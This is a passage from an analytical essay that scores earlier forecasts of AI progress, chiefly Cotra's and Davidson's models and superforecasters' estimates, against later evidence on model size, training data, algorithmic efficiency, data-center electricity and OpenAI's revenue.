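Sparse models also make the trillion-parameter milestone nearly meaningless. Google passed it in 2021 with the Switch Transformer (1.7 trillion) and GLaM (1.2 trillion). A forecast in 2020 of a trillion-parameter model within a year or two would have been right, but readers could have inferred little from it about compute or ability. Early evidence did not clearly favor sparse models, either. Hoffmann and colleagues cited a study in which the advantage of sparse models shrank as they grew, but warned that the study had trained every model on the same amount of text and might have underestimated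 the gains.

It isn't clear how to apply the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter to a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is close to the ratio if all parameters are counted (22 tokens each) but far above it if only active parameters are counted (400 each).

### Whether there is enough text

Under the 2020 rule, the supply of training text was hardly a constraint, since even the 38-trillion-parameter model would need only 2.2 trillion tokens. It became a serious constraint with the Chinchilla result, in which Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that an optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, over 700 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

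The tournament teams that expected a shortage of text were right that models would stay small, but training still became expensive because developers found far more text than they had been using. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3 four years earlier.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a dense model with 15 trillion parameters, using 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 50 times as much as Grok 4. Overtrained models would use up the stock in much smaller training runs. For a run the size of Grok 4's, the half-sized model in the table above needs about 100 trillion tokens and the third-sized one about 250 trillion.

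These limits are not strict, because developers can reuse text, generate more of it with existing models, or train on images, audio and video. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments never went through their whole collection of text, so their formula doesn't show how much a model gains from training on the same text again.

### What the error does to the forecasts

The mistake about model size has little effect on forecasts of how much compute developers would use, since a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses the same compute whether the model has 38 trillion parameters or 2 trillion. It matters more for forecasts of what that compute would achieve. Under the loss formula with equal exponents, an optimal model could match GPT-3 with about 1.7 times less compute. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the saving over the 2020 rule grows to a factor of 13. Anyone who expected developers to keep following that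 rule would have underestimated the best models of 2025. In a forecast such as Cotra's, this saving counts as algorithmic progress, which Astral Codex Ten identifies as the source of the largest error in both her model and Davidson's.

The Chinchilla correction is a bigger problem for forecasts based on the size of the brain. At 20 tokens per parameter, Cotra's model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about 120 times as much text as her median values imply and 20 times Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of public text. Training it would take about 10³¹ FLOP, a hundred times the 10²⁹ FLOP that her median values give for a horizon of one second. Taken alone, the correction makes a brain-sized model harder to train and moves the forecast date of transformative AI later.

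But developers have made rapid progress with models far smaller than that, at least among the models they have described. At five tokens a second, DeepSeek-V3 performs about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, about 27,000 times fewer than Cotra assumed for a transformative model. It has about 450 times fewer parameters, even counting the inactive ones. This gap weakens the case for using the brain's size to predict the size of useful models, but it doesn't refute Cotra's estimate, because DeepSeek-V3 is not transformative AI. The leading closed models may also be much larger. Cotra mentioned mixture-of-experts models as an exception to her fixed ratio between computation and parameters, and that design has since become common.

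Her genome anchor, which sets the number of parameters equal to the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA, was too low. DeepSeek-V3 has almost 900 times as many parameters in total. Her two biological estimates are more than five orders of magnitude apart, and the model falls near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Its size reflects DeepSeek's decisions about memory, running costs and training text, which neither estimate includes.

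## The rate of algorithmic progress

The Chinchilla correction is one example of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected all such improvements together to halve the computation needed for transformative AI every 2 to 3.5 years. Epoch AI later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models.

### How Cotra chose her halving times

Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown. They trained later image classifiers from scratch, mostly with public code, and counted the FLOP each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to reach that level, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

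The exact size of the measured gain depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also found that a smoother learning-rate schedule often made the newer models look two to four times as efficient.

Cotra had two other sources. Better software had halved the running time on a standard set of optimization problems every 13 months for 21 years. Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, according to a summary by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

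She thought these rates were probably too fast for transformative AI. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she argued that large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas no one could yet measure progress toward training a transformative model. Halving the computation for such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She therefore lengthened the halving times, but acknowledged "massive room for judgment" about how much. She had spent less time on this than on any of the other three main parts of her model.

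Cotra gave each biological anchor its own halving time for the computation needed for transformative AI, and its own limit on the total reduction by 2100. For the anchor based on a human lifetime, the computation needed would halve every 3.5 years and fall at most 100-fold. For the evolution anchor, it would halve every two years and fall at most 100,000-fold. She reasoned that if transformative AI already needs relatively little computation, there is less room to reduce it further.

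### The superforecasters' estimate

Forecasters in the persuasion tournament predicted how much training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and 2030. The superforecasters' medians imply that the computation needed for training would halve every 1.6 years. The superforecasters were usually more cautious than Cotra, but here they expected faster progress than she did.

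The superforecasters were answering an easier question than Cotra, though, since hers was about transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* estimates that Cotra multiplied the halving times in her sources by about 1.7. The same adjustment raises the superforecasters' 1.6 years to 2.7, near the middle of her range.

Teams that expected a slowdown argued that researchers now cared more about large models and accuracy than about efficiency, and that a good image classifier might need some minimum amount of computation. One team noted that no one had submitted to OpenAI's public leaderboard for efficient training. Another pointed to newer classifiers that seemed to need much less computation than EfficientNet, so large gains might already have happened without anyone measuring them.

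*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares these forecasts with an analysis that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu published two months after the tournament. They estimated that algorithms for computer vision had improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold. The superforecasters' 90% range was 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.2- to 1.6-fold. Their forecast therefore looks too low, but the comparison isn't conclusive, because the analysis covers earlier years and isn't limited to AlexNet's level of accuracy.

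### What five years of compounding does

| Source | Computation needed halves every | Yearly gain | Gain after five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, slowest anchor | 3.5 years | 1.2-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Cotra, fastest anchors | 2 years | 1.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| Superforecasters, image classification | 1.6 years | 1.5-fold | 8.7-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classification | 16 months | 1.7-fold | 13-fold |
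| Epoch AI, language models | about 7.6 months | 3-fold | 243-fold |

Astral Codex Ten summarizes Cotra's forecast as 30% a year. At that rate, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient in five years, about 1/65 of the 243-fold gain in the last row. The difference looks less extreme when measured in time, because at threefold a year, the progress she expected over five years takes about 14 months.

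Davidson is harder to score. In his slides, he estimates past algorithmic progress at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.5, close to Epoch AI's figure. But Astral Codex Ten groups him with Cotra at about 30% a year. The lower figure may come from the settings of his interactive model, while the slides describe the previous decade.

### Measuring progress in language models

The threefold figure is itself an estimate, and a much less direct one than counting the FLOP needed to match AlexNet. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The results show how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, another collection that researchers have used for many years. The researchers, most of them at Epoch AI, then added yearly progress to Chinchilla's loss formula. In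 simplified form, their version is:

loss = A / (N × n^t)^α + B / (D × d^t)^β

N and D are again the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and t is the number of years since a base year. Each year, better methods multiply the value of each parameter by n and the value of each token by d. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so algorithmic progress alone multiplies effective compute by n × d a year.

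The best fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or yearly gains of about 6.3-fold down to 1.8-fold. In the conference version of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or yearly gains of about 64-fold down to 1.5-fold, and the lower figure is barely above Cotra's fastest rate.

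The range is wide partly because developers introduced better methods and larger models at the same time, which makes their contributions hard to separate. The fitted trend implies that algorithms improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, or about threefold a year. But Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and they warn against assuming that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one.

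Most of the period they studied came before Cotra's report. They also tested whether progress had sped up by comparing the rates before and after various years. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but usually only slightly, and the data were too noisy to rule out a modest change. The results therefore show little sign of a sudden acceleration after 2020 that would explain her error. Language models had apparently been improving faster than image classifiers for years, but no one had measured their progress this way.

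DeepSeek-V3 allows a rough check on the years after her forecast. DeepSeek trained it with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute and released it in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. If the two models were equally good, algorithmic efficiency rose 2.8-fold a year, or 2.2-fold counting from August 2022, when OpenAI is thought to have trained GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 is better at software tasks, so the true rate on those tasks was higher, but one pair of models isn't enough to estimate how much higher.

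### Matching old models and building new ones

Hernandez and Brown measured catch-up progress, the rate at which AI needs less computation to repeat something it can already do. Cotra needed the rate for something no AI had done. The two rates can differ because researchers may reduce the computation most before the first success. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, an early DeepMind program that learned to play video games. Enlarging it until it played Go as well as AlphaGo might easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo needed. A comparison that starts with AlphaGo leaves out that reduction.

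Measuring catch-up progress can also overstate progress at the frontier. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model's training compute then excludes the compute used to train the larger one. This may help explain why, according to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer GPU are a year or less behind the leading models. Epoch AI also found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. That is over threefold a year, but prices depend on chips, competition and profit margins as well as algorithms.

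Comparisons over short periods can give very high yearly rates. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and DeepSeek matched it five months later with about a tenth of the compute. At that pace, the gain over a year would be more than 200-fold. Most of the difference probably came from design choices, since Meta had used a dense model when sparse ones were already available. The same problem affects the fastest results in Hernandez and Brown's study, such as a fivefold gain in two months on the video game Dota. They caution that these results came from single research groups and may not be comparable with the work of a whole field.

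### Gains that grow with scale

The measured rate also depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares Transformers, the design behind the GPT models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. At the performance a Transformer reaches with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the tested improvements combined gave only a 7.9-fold gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be about 20-fold, which is less than the gain from better hardware. Much larger gains appear only in much larger training runs.

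This may be one reason AlexNet was a poor guide. EfficientNet matched it with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly 30 million times less than OpenAI used for GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten similarly suggests that AlexNet was an easy target on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements. Hernandez and Brown's data give this explanation only limited support. When they chose a harder target on ImageNet, the halving time was 17 months instead of 16. But on machine translation, the computation needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

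Estimates differ on how much algorithmic progress came from the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimate that it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about 20% of all progress on a logarithmic scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the logarithmic gain at 2023 scales to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and most of the rest to the Chinchilla correction.

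The second estimate would greatly shrink Cotra's error, because the Transformer was already in use in 2020, her base year. If the total gain was 22,000-fold, the remaining 28% comes to about 16-fold. Even if all of that came between 2017 and 2023, the rate would be only 1.6-fold a year. This calculation combines two studies that used different methods, and it covers only the improvements that the researchers tested. Still, it shows that a long-run average isn't a safe guide to the years after 2020 if a single invention produced most of the gain.

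Scale-dependent gains also complicate the idea of effective compute. Cotra multiplied physical compute by algorithmic efficiency as if the two were independent. But if a better method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 in a small run and 13 in a large one, developers get part of their algorithmic progress by building larger clusters.

### Better data and post-training

Ho and colleagues can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. If developers remove repetitive or badly written pages, the model may learn more from each token, and this appears in the formula as greater efficiency. Epoch AI likewise attributes the threefold yearly fall in training requirements to both new techniques and improved data. Someone studying algorithms alone would want to subtract the contribution of data, but it belongs in the total for Cotra's purpose because better data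 also lowers the computation needed.

Post-training affects the estimate in the opposite direction. It is what developers do after a model has learned to predict text, such as training it on examples of good answers or rewarding it for solving problems. Ho and colleagues left out these methods, along with techniques such as prompting a model to reason step by step. A test of how well a model predicts Wikipedia text would hardly register the kind of improvement OpenAI got from post-training in GPT-5.

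However, some of the gain from post-training is temporary. According to Epoch AI, in early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing the computation for this stage so quickly that they did not expect to keep up the pace for more than one or two years. Models trained to reason at length also use more computation for each answer, so some of the computation moves from training to use. A fair estimate would have to subtract both effects, but including post-training would probably still raise the rate above threefold for mathematics and programming, where it has helped most.

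### How large the error was

The next table compares several estimates of algorithmic progress with the 3.7-fold gain Cotra expected over five years. The Chinchilla row uses the compute saved, relative to the 2020 scaling rule, on a training run the size of Grok 4's.

| Reading of the evidence | Yearly gain | Gain after five years | Cotra's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow end of the conference version's 90% interval | 1.5-fold | 6.6-fold | 1.8 times too low |
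| Progress other than the Transformer | 1.6-fold | 10-fold | 2.8 times too low |
| Chinchilla correction alone | 1.7-fold | 13-fold | 3.5 times too low |
| Slow end of Ho and colleagues' 95% interval | 1.8-fold | 18-fold | 5 times too low |
| Ho and colleagues' best fit | 2.7-fold | 141-fold | 38 times too low |
| Epoch AI's rounded figure | 3-fold | 243-fold | 65 times too low |
| Fast end of Ho and colleagues' 95% interval | 6.3-fold | 10,000-fold | 2,800 times too low |

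Cotra's forecast was too low by every estimate, but the size of the error varies widely. The Chinchilla row is perhaps the most useful lower estimate, because it counts a single known discovery and leaves out everything else that developers improved after 2020. Ho and colleagues calculated a smaller reduction in compute from the same discovery, a factor of two to four, at the scale of the leading models of early 2024. Even that is comparable to the 2.9-fold gain that Cotra's forecast implies from all sources between 2020 and 2024.

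The best remaining argument for her figure is that none of these studies measured progress toward transformative AI. She assumed a slower rate than benchmarks showed because researchers can work on benchmarks directly. Predicting text is a broader task than classifying photographs, but it is still a benchmark of that kind. If some abilities needed for transformative AI have improved much more slowly, her figure could be more accurate than the table suggests.

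If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would also reach her limits on total improvement very early. For the lifetime anchor, she allowed a 100-fold reduction in compute by 2100, which would take only a little over four years at that rate.

### What the evidence of 2020 supported

If Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's 16 months without adjustment, her five-year forecast would have been 13-fold, too low by a factor of 18 instead of 65. In orders of magnitude, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error and the choice of image classification for the rest.

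The same study contained better evidence in its result for translation, the task closest to language modeling, which works out to a 3.9-fold gain each year. The geometric mean of the translation and image classification rates is 2.6-fold a year, or about 110-fold over five years. That is within a factor of about two of Epoch AI's figure. Forecasters had some reason to discount the translation result, since it covered only three years and ended with the invention of the Transformer.

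Hernandez and Brown also argued that their method underestimated progress. They suggested that the advances behind new abilities might be worth another factor of 100 or more, on top of the 25-fold gain they had measured up to 2018. A factor of 100 would bring the total to 2,500-fold in six years, or 3.7-fold a year. They called this part of their study speculative and supported it only with argument. But it addressed the same problem as Cotra's adjustment, how to estimate the compute needed for an ability that AI doesn't yet have, and it pointed toward faster progress, while her adjustment pointed toward slower progress.

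Two years after her report, Marius Hobbhahn predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He wanted to replace her fixed values with a probability distribution, but this would have helped only if the distribution was wide enough to include threefold gains a year. The sources she relied on gave doubling times of 13 to 36 months, which correspond to gains of 1.3- to 1.9-fold a year. Including the translation result would have extended the range to almost fourfold. The superforecasters gave a range, but its upper end was only 1.6-fold.

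By 2023, forecasters had more data and used wider ranges. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* lets users set the rate of algorithmic progress. Hadshar gives two versions of the model's default 80% range, one equivalent to 1.6- to 4.5-fold a year and the other to 2.2- to 5.6-fold. Both ranges include threefold but none of the rates that Cotra used.

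## Electricity for data centers

Every FLOP takes electricity, even as better algorithms let developers do more with each one. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A data center that draws one gigawatt for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh), and 1,000 GWh make a terawatt-hour (TWh).

### Energy in the AI forecasts

Cotra's model accounts for electricity only through the price of computation, because the rent for a chip covers the cloud company's electricity bill. None of its four inputs is an amount of power, so the model assumes that a developer with enough money can always find a site with enough electricity to run the chips.

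One of her limits, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, does imply a level of energy efficiency. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys about 51 million joules, so chips at the cap would have to perform 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule even if they were free. That is about 70,000 times what an H100 achieves in practice. But her projected prices don't approach the cap until the second half of the century, so it has no effect on her forecasts for the 2020s.

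Davidson lists his model's main limits in the summary that Open Philanthropy published in 2023. They include caps on the shares of world output spent on computation and on hardware and software research, ceilings on how good chips and algorithms can become, and a delay between designing a chip and producing it, but not electricity. The model also includes tasks that only machines and equipment can do, which limits economic output but not how many chips can run. Davidson guessed that even unlimited numbers of human-level AIs would raise output only about sixfold without more equipment.

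In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), he expected the speed at which companies could design and manufacture chips, not their willingness to pay, to limit the growth of the world's computation after wake-up. To estimate that speed, he looked at chipmakers' revenue growth, the growth of munitions production in the Second World War, and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. He settled on growth of about 22% a year. These comparisons don't include power plants or transmission lines, which can take as long to build as a chip factory.

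The persuasion tournament's questions that Hadshar matched to Cotra's inputs cover hardware prices, spending and algorithms, but not power.

### What energy forecasters expected

In 2020, forecasters had good reason to leave electricity out of their AI forecasts. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that year in the journal Science that the world's data centers had used 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, while doing about 6.5 times as much computing. Servers had become more efficient, and companies had moved work from small server rooms to large data centers with less idle equipment and better cooling. Masanet and colleagues thought that further efficiency gains could let computing double once more with little extra electricity.

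The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centers used about 415 TWh in 2024, twice the 2018 figure. The two estimates use different methods, so the exact growth is uncertain, but demand was clearly no longer flat. Part of the earlier saving came from moving work out of inefficient server rooms, which can be done only once for the same work. AI also added a new kind of demand, from chips that draw a lot of power and run most of the time.

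Alex de Vries made the best-known early projection of AI's electricity use. In 2023, he estimated that Nvidia might ship 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027. He calculated that one year's shipments would use 85 to 134 TWh a year if they ran constantly at their rated power, which was 6.5 kilowatts for the A100 model and 10.2 for the H100.

His projection seems to have come true about two years early. Epoch AI estimates that companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. An H100 in one of Nvidia's eight-chip servers accounts for about 1.3 kilowatts. The newer Blackwell servers draw more power but do much more computation, so they need only about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At full power, the chips sold in 2025 would use between 90 and 145 TWh a year, probably nearer the lower figure because most of them were Blackwells. This total includes other companies' chips, which de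 Vries left out, so Nvidia alone may have been slightly below his range. Like AMD's market forecasts, his projection was too low because chip production grew faster than he expected.

The IEA expected total demand to grow faster than this. In January 2024, it projected that data centers and cryptocurrency mining would together use 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a central estimate of about 800. Cryptocurrency made up about 160 TWh of the central estimate, which leaves about 640 for data centers. Data centers used about 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from 2024. If their use grows by 17% again, it will reach about 570 TWh in 2026, and the central estimate will have been about 13% too high, a small error compared with those in most forecasts about AI.

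American grid planners forecast the peak demand their networks must meet. According to the consultancy Grid Strategies, they expected it to rise by 23 GW over five years in their 2022 forecasts, by 38 GW in their 2023 forecasts, and by 128 GW in their 2024 forecasts with the latest updates included. These forecasts run to 2027 and beyond, so it is too early to score them. The revisions show that planners soon considered their earlier forecasts much too low, but the newer ones could be too high because developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project, and some projects will never be built.

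### The electricity for one training run

The energy needed for a training run depends on its size and the chips it uses. For example, a run might require 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, and use H100s at 40% utilization. Each chip would deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second and draw about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling.

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours

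350 million chip-hours × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 490 GWh

The developer needs about 145,000 chips and 200 MW to finish in 100 days. Taking twice as long would halve the power needed but use the same total energy.

At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $34 million. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost about $700 million, so electricity makes up about 5% of the rent. Cottier and colleagues similarly found that energy was 2–6% of the cost of developing leading models. If the price of electricity doubled, the run would cost about 5% more.

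At the same rent, leaving 145,000 chips idle costs about $7 million a day, so a five-day delay costs the developer as much as all the electricity for the run. A company in this position will pay well above the market price for power it can have immediately. Access to electricity can therefore determine when a project opens, even when electricity is a small part of the budget.

The next table applies the same calculation to the runs that the older forecasts imply, using H100s in every case.

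| Training run | FLOP | Electricity | Power over 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, end of 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 24 GWh | 10 MW |
| Cotra's original path, 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 390 GWh | 160 MW |
| Grok 4, estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 490 GWh | 200 MW |
| Cotra's original path, 2040 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 4,900 TWh | 2,000 GW |
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, July 2025 | 2.6 × 10³¹ | 25,000 TWh | 10,500 GW |

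The run in the last row would need 25,000 TWh, which is most of the electricity the world uses in a year, so a power limit would have ruled it out. A budget limit would also have ruled it out, as Carey pointed out in 2018. The runs that Cotra and the superforecasters expected by 2025 were small enough for a single site.

With chips from 2022, Cotra's training run for 2040 would take more electricity than the United States uses in a year. If energy efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, as she assumed computing power per dollar would, the run needs about 33 TWh, or 14 GW for 100 days. That is still a lot of power for one project, and her model doesn't account for the difficulty of supplying it.

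### Larger sites and longer queues

The rise in data centers' electricity use from 415 TWh in 2024 to 485 TWh in 2025 equals an extra 8 GW running all year. AI could account for all of it. If chips take a quarter to install, the number of H100-equivalents in operation rose from about 7 million to about 16 million during 2025. At roughly 1 kilowatt each, the additional 9 million would draw about 9 GW by the end of the year. This comparison is rough because chips don't always run at full power and the 8 GW is an average over the year.

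Power demand at the largest AI sites has grown faster than the total for all data centers. The 24,000 A100s that OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2022 would have drawn about 20 MW. In 2024, xAI opened a data center in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, which need about 140 MW at 1.4 kW each. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of 1.2 GW, about 60 times the power of the GPT-4 cluster.

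IFP gives a lower figure for clusters of about 100,000 accelerators, "tens of megawatts", which probably counts only the chips. It argues that staying at the frontier will require five-gigawatt clusters within five years, because the computation used for the most powerful models grows about fivefold a year. Five gigawatts is about 36 times the power of the Memphis site when it opened, but at that rate computation would grow 3,125-fold in five years. More efficient chips and longer training runs would have to supply the remaining factor of nearly 90. If they can't, either five gigawatts is too little or the growth of computation will slow.

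Connecting a site of this size to the grid can take years, because the utility may have to build substations and transmission lines first. By late 2025, large customers in Texas, mostly data centers, had asked the state's grid operator for more than 200 GW. The grid's record demand was about 85 GW, set in August 2023, so most of these requests can't be for projects that will open soon. In 2026, Texas paused approvals.

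Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power. xAI built its Memphis data center in about four months and ran it partly on mobile gas turbines until it could get more electricity from the grid. The regional utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, approved a supply of 150 MW in November 2024, after the site had opened. Electricity from small turbines usually costs more than grid electricity, and the turbines pollute the air nearby, but they let xAI use its chips months earlier.

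The supply of turbines, transformers and switchgear can't grow quickly either, because their makers are slow to expand. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the limits to AI investment, estimates that a new factory for such equipment makes sense only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years, since the factory takes decades to pay for itself. These manufacturers have low profit margins and have lost money before when demand rose and then collapsed. They can't count on demand lasting until 2040, even though data-center developers may be willing to pay almost any price for a turbine this year.

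### Whether power held back computation

Claims that power is the main limit on AI became common in 2024. That March, *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) argued that data-center capacity was limiting the AI buildout more than chip supply. It said training was affected most because training chips generally have to be in one place to communicate quickly. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* goes further and calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress".

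Companies have reported such shortages themselves. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a shortage of finished buildings with power had replaced a shortage of chips as the company's problem, leaving it with chips it couldn't plug in. This is strong evidence that power and construction were delaying at least one of the largest buyers of chips. It doesn't show how much each contributed to the delay, because a data center needs both a grid connection and finished systems such as cooling before it can run.

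However, the world's stock of AI chips grew about 4.4-fold in 2024, the year Patel and colleagues described the shortage, and 2.9-fold in 2025. Epoch AI also found that advanced packaging and memory limited chip production in 2025. Shortages of chips and power can exist at once, since one company may have spare chips while another has spare power. But Nvidia's sales kept rising. If power had been the main limit for the whole industry, unused chips would have piled up and buyers would have cut their orders.

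The possible effect of delays can be estimated from the growth rate. Since 2024, the computing power that companies add has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the whole stock grows at that rate and every chip waits an extra quarter for a powered building, the amount in operation at any time falls by about a fifth:

1 − 1 ÷ 2.5^0.25 ≈ 0.20

Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 give a similar result. If chips take two quarters to install instead of one, the number of H100-equivalents in operation falls from 16 million to 12 million. Even if a lack of power caused all of that difference, it reduced the world's AI computing capacity by 25%. A full year's delay for every chip would have reduced it by 60%, but there is no sign of a delay that long in the sales or installation figures.

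These estimates leave out chips that buyers never ordered because they had nowhere to put them. No one has measured that effect, and it may have grown by 2026 as sites became larger and the easiest grid connections were taken. Still, the evidence suggests that from 2023 to 2025 limited power mainly affected where and when companies built data centers, and what they paid. Companies moved to places with available power, bought their own turbines and spread training runs over several sites. Limited power probably reduced total computation somewhat, but computation still grew quickly. The pause in Texas mostly affects sites that would have opened later, so it can't have had much effect on computation in those years.

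More efficient chips also eased the electricity constraint. CSIS describes AI capability as depending on the growth of power multiplied by improvements in hardware, software and operations, which it proposes measuring in tokens per joule. By that formula, computation can grow much faster than electricity use. Blackwell servers need nearly 40% less electricity than H100 servers for each unit of peak 8-bit computation, so the same grid connection could support about 1.6 times as much computation.

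### What a power limit would have changed

Adding a power limit to the old forecasts would not have made them more accurate for 2023 to 2026. The superforecasters and Davidson already expected computation to grow more slowly than it did, and a limit could only have lowered their forecasts further. Cotra's 2025 training run fitted within the power available, so a limit would not have changed it. By Astral Codex Ten's figures, effective compute grew about three times as fast as Cotra and Davidson expected, so the large errors came from underestimating what drove growth.

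The limit doesn't change Cotra's forecast for 2030 either. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by then. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing, while communication delays between chips would matter only at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more. On Cotra's original path, a run in 2030 would use about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 22 times less than the run Epoch AI considered feasible. With her revised price of computation, it would use about 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still less than half the limit.

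Epoch AI was fairly optimistic about efficiency. It expected single campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, which could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At the efficiency of the Grok 4 example, a 5 GW campus would perform only 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. Reaching the top of the range would therefore require about 24 times as much computation per unit of power capacity, through better chips, lower precision and longer runs. If those gains are smaller, power could constrain Cotra's revised path around 2030.

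Power matters more to Davidson's scenarios, because they involve sudden growth. His *Takeoff speeds report* describes a company that buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and uses it to make the largest training run 100 times larger. A run 100 times larger than Grok 4's would need about 49 TWh on H100s, or 20 GW for 100 days. With chips twice as efficient, it would still need 10 GW, which is more than the growth in average demand from all the world's data centers in 2025. A company can buy the chips with one contract, but it would have to get the power from many existing sites or spend several years on construction. A power limit would slow this kind of jump and so make the fastest of his takeoff scenarios less likely.

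The same problem arises after training. Davidson calculated that by the time someone trains AGI, there could be enough computation to run about 10 trillion copies, each needing 10¹⁶ FLOP a second with 2020 algorithms. Even if algorithms were 1,000 times as efficient by then, and chips did 1,000 times as much computation per joule as an H100, running all the copies would take about 350 GW, more than 70% of the average electricity use of the United States. He concluded that the computation for running AI would rarely limit automation, which may well be true with far fewer copies. But his estimate of how many could run depends on a supply of electricity that no one has yet planned to build.

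## Revenue and the investors' response

Companies began building these data centers when AI products earned very little. OpenAI's 2022 revenue was $28 million, less than it spent training GPT-4 that year. Forecasters of the industry's growth therefore had to judge how fast revenue would rise and how long investors would fund AI before it did.

### OpenAI's forecasts of its own revenue

In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022) reported in *Exclusive-ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* that OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. They cited three unnamed people who had heard OpenAI's pitch to investors. OpenAI declined to comment.

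Scoring this forecast requires separating booked revenue from annualized revenue. Booked revenue is what a company earns over a period. Annualized revenue, or the run rate, is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, and for a fast-growing company it is much higher than its revenue over the past year. According to Bend Bulletin's *Despite drama, ChatGPT maker OpenAI is growing revenue at a rapid pace* (2024), OpenAI earned about $133 million a month at the end of 2023, a run rate of $1.6 billion. That run rate is eight times the forecast for 2023, but OpenAI's booked revenue for the year was lower because it earned far less than $133 million in most months.

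The best evidence for booked revenue comes from documents that the New York Times saw in September 2024. Its article, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2024), gives ChatGPT's 2023 revenue as $700 million, so OpenAI's forecast for that year was at least 3.5 times too low. Fortune (2024) reports from the same documents that OpenAI expected $3.7 billion for 2024, which makes the forecast for that year 3.7 times too low, although the last months of the 2024 figure were still a projection.

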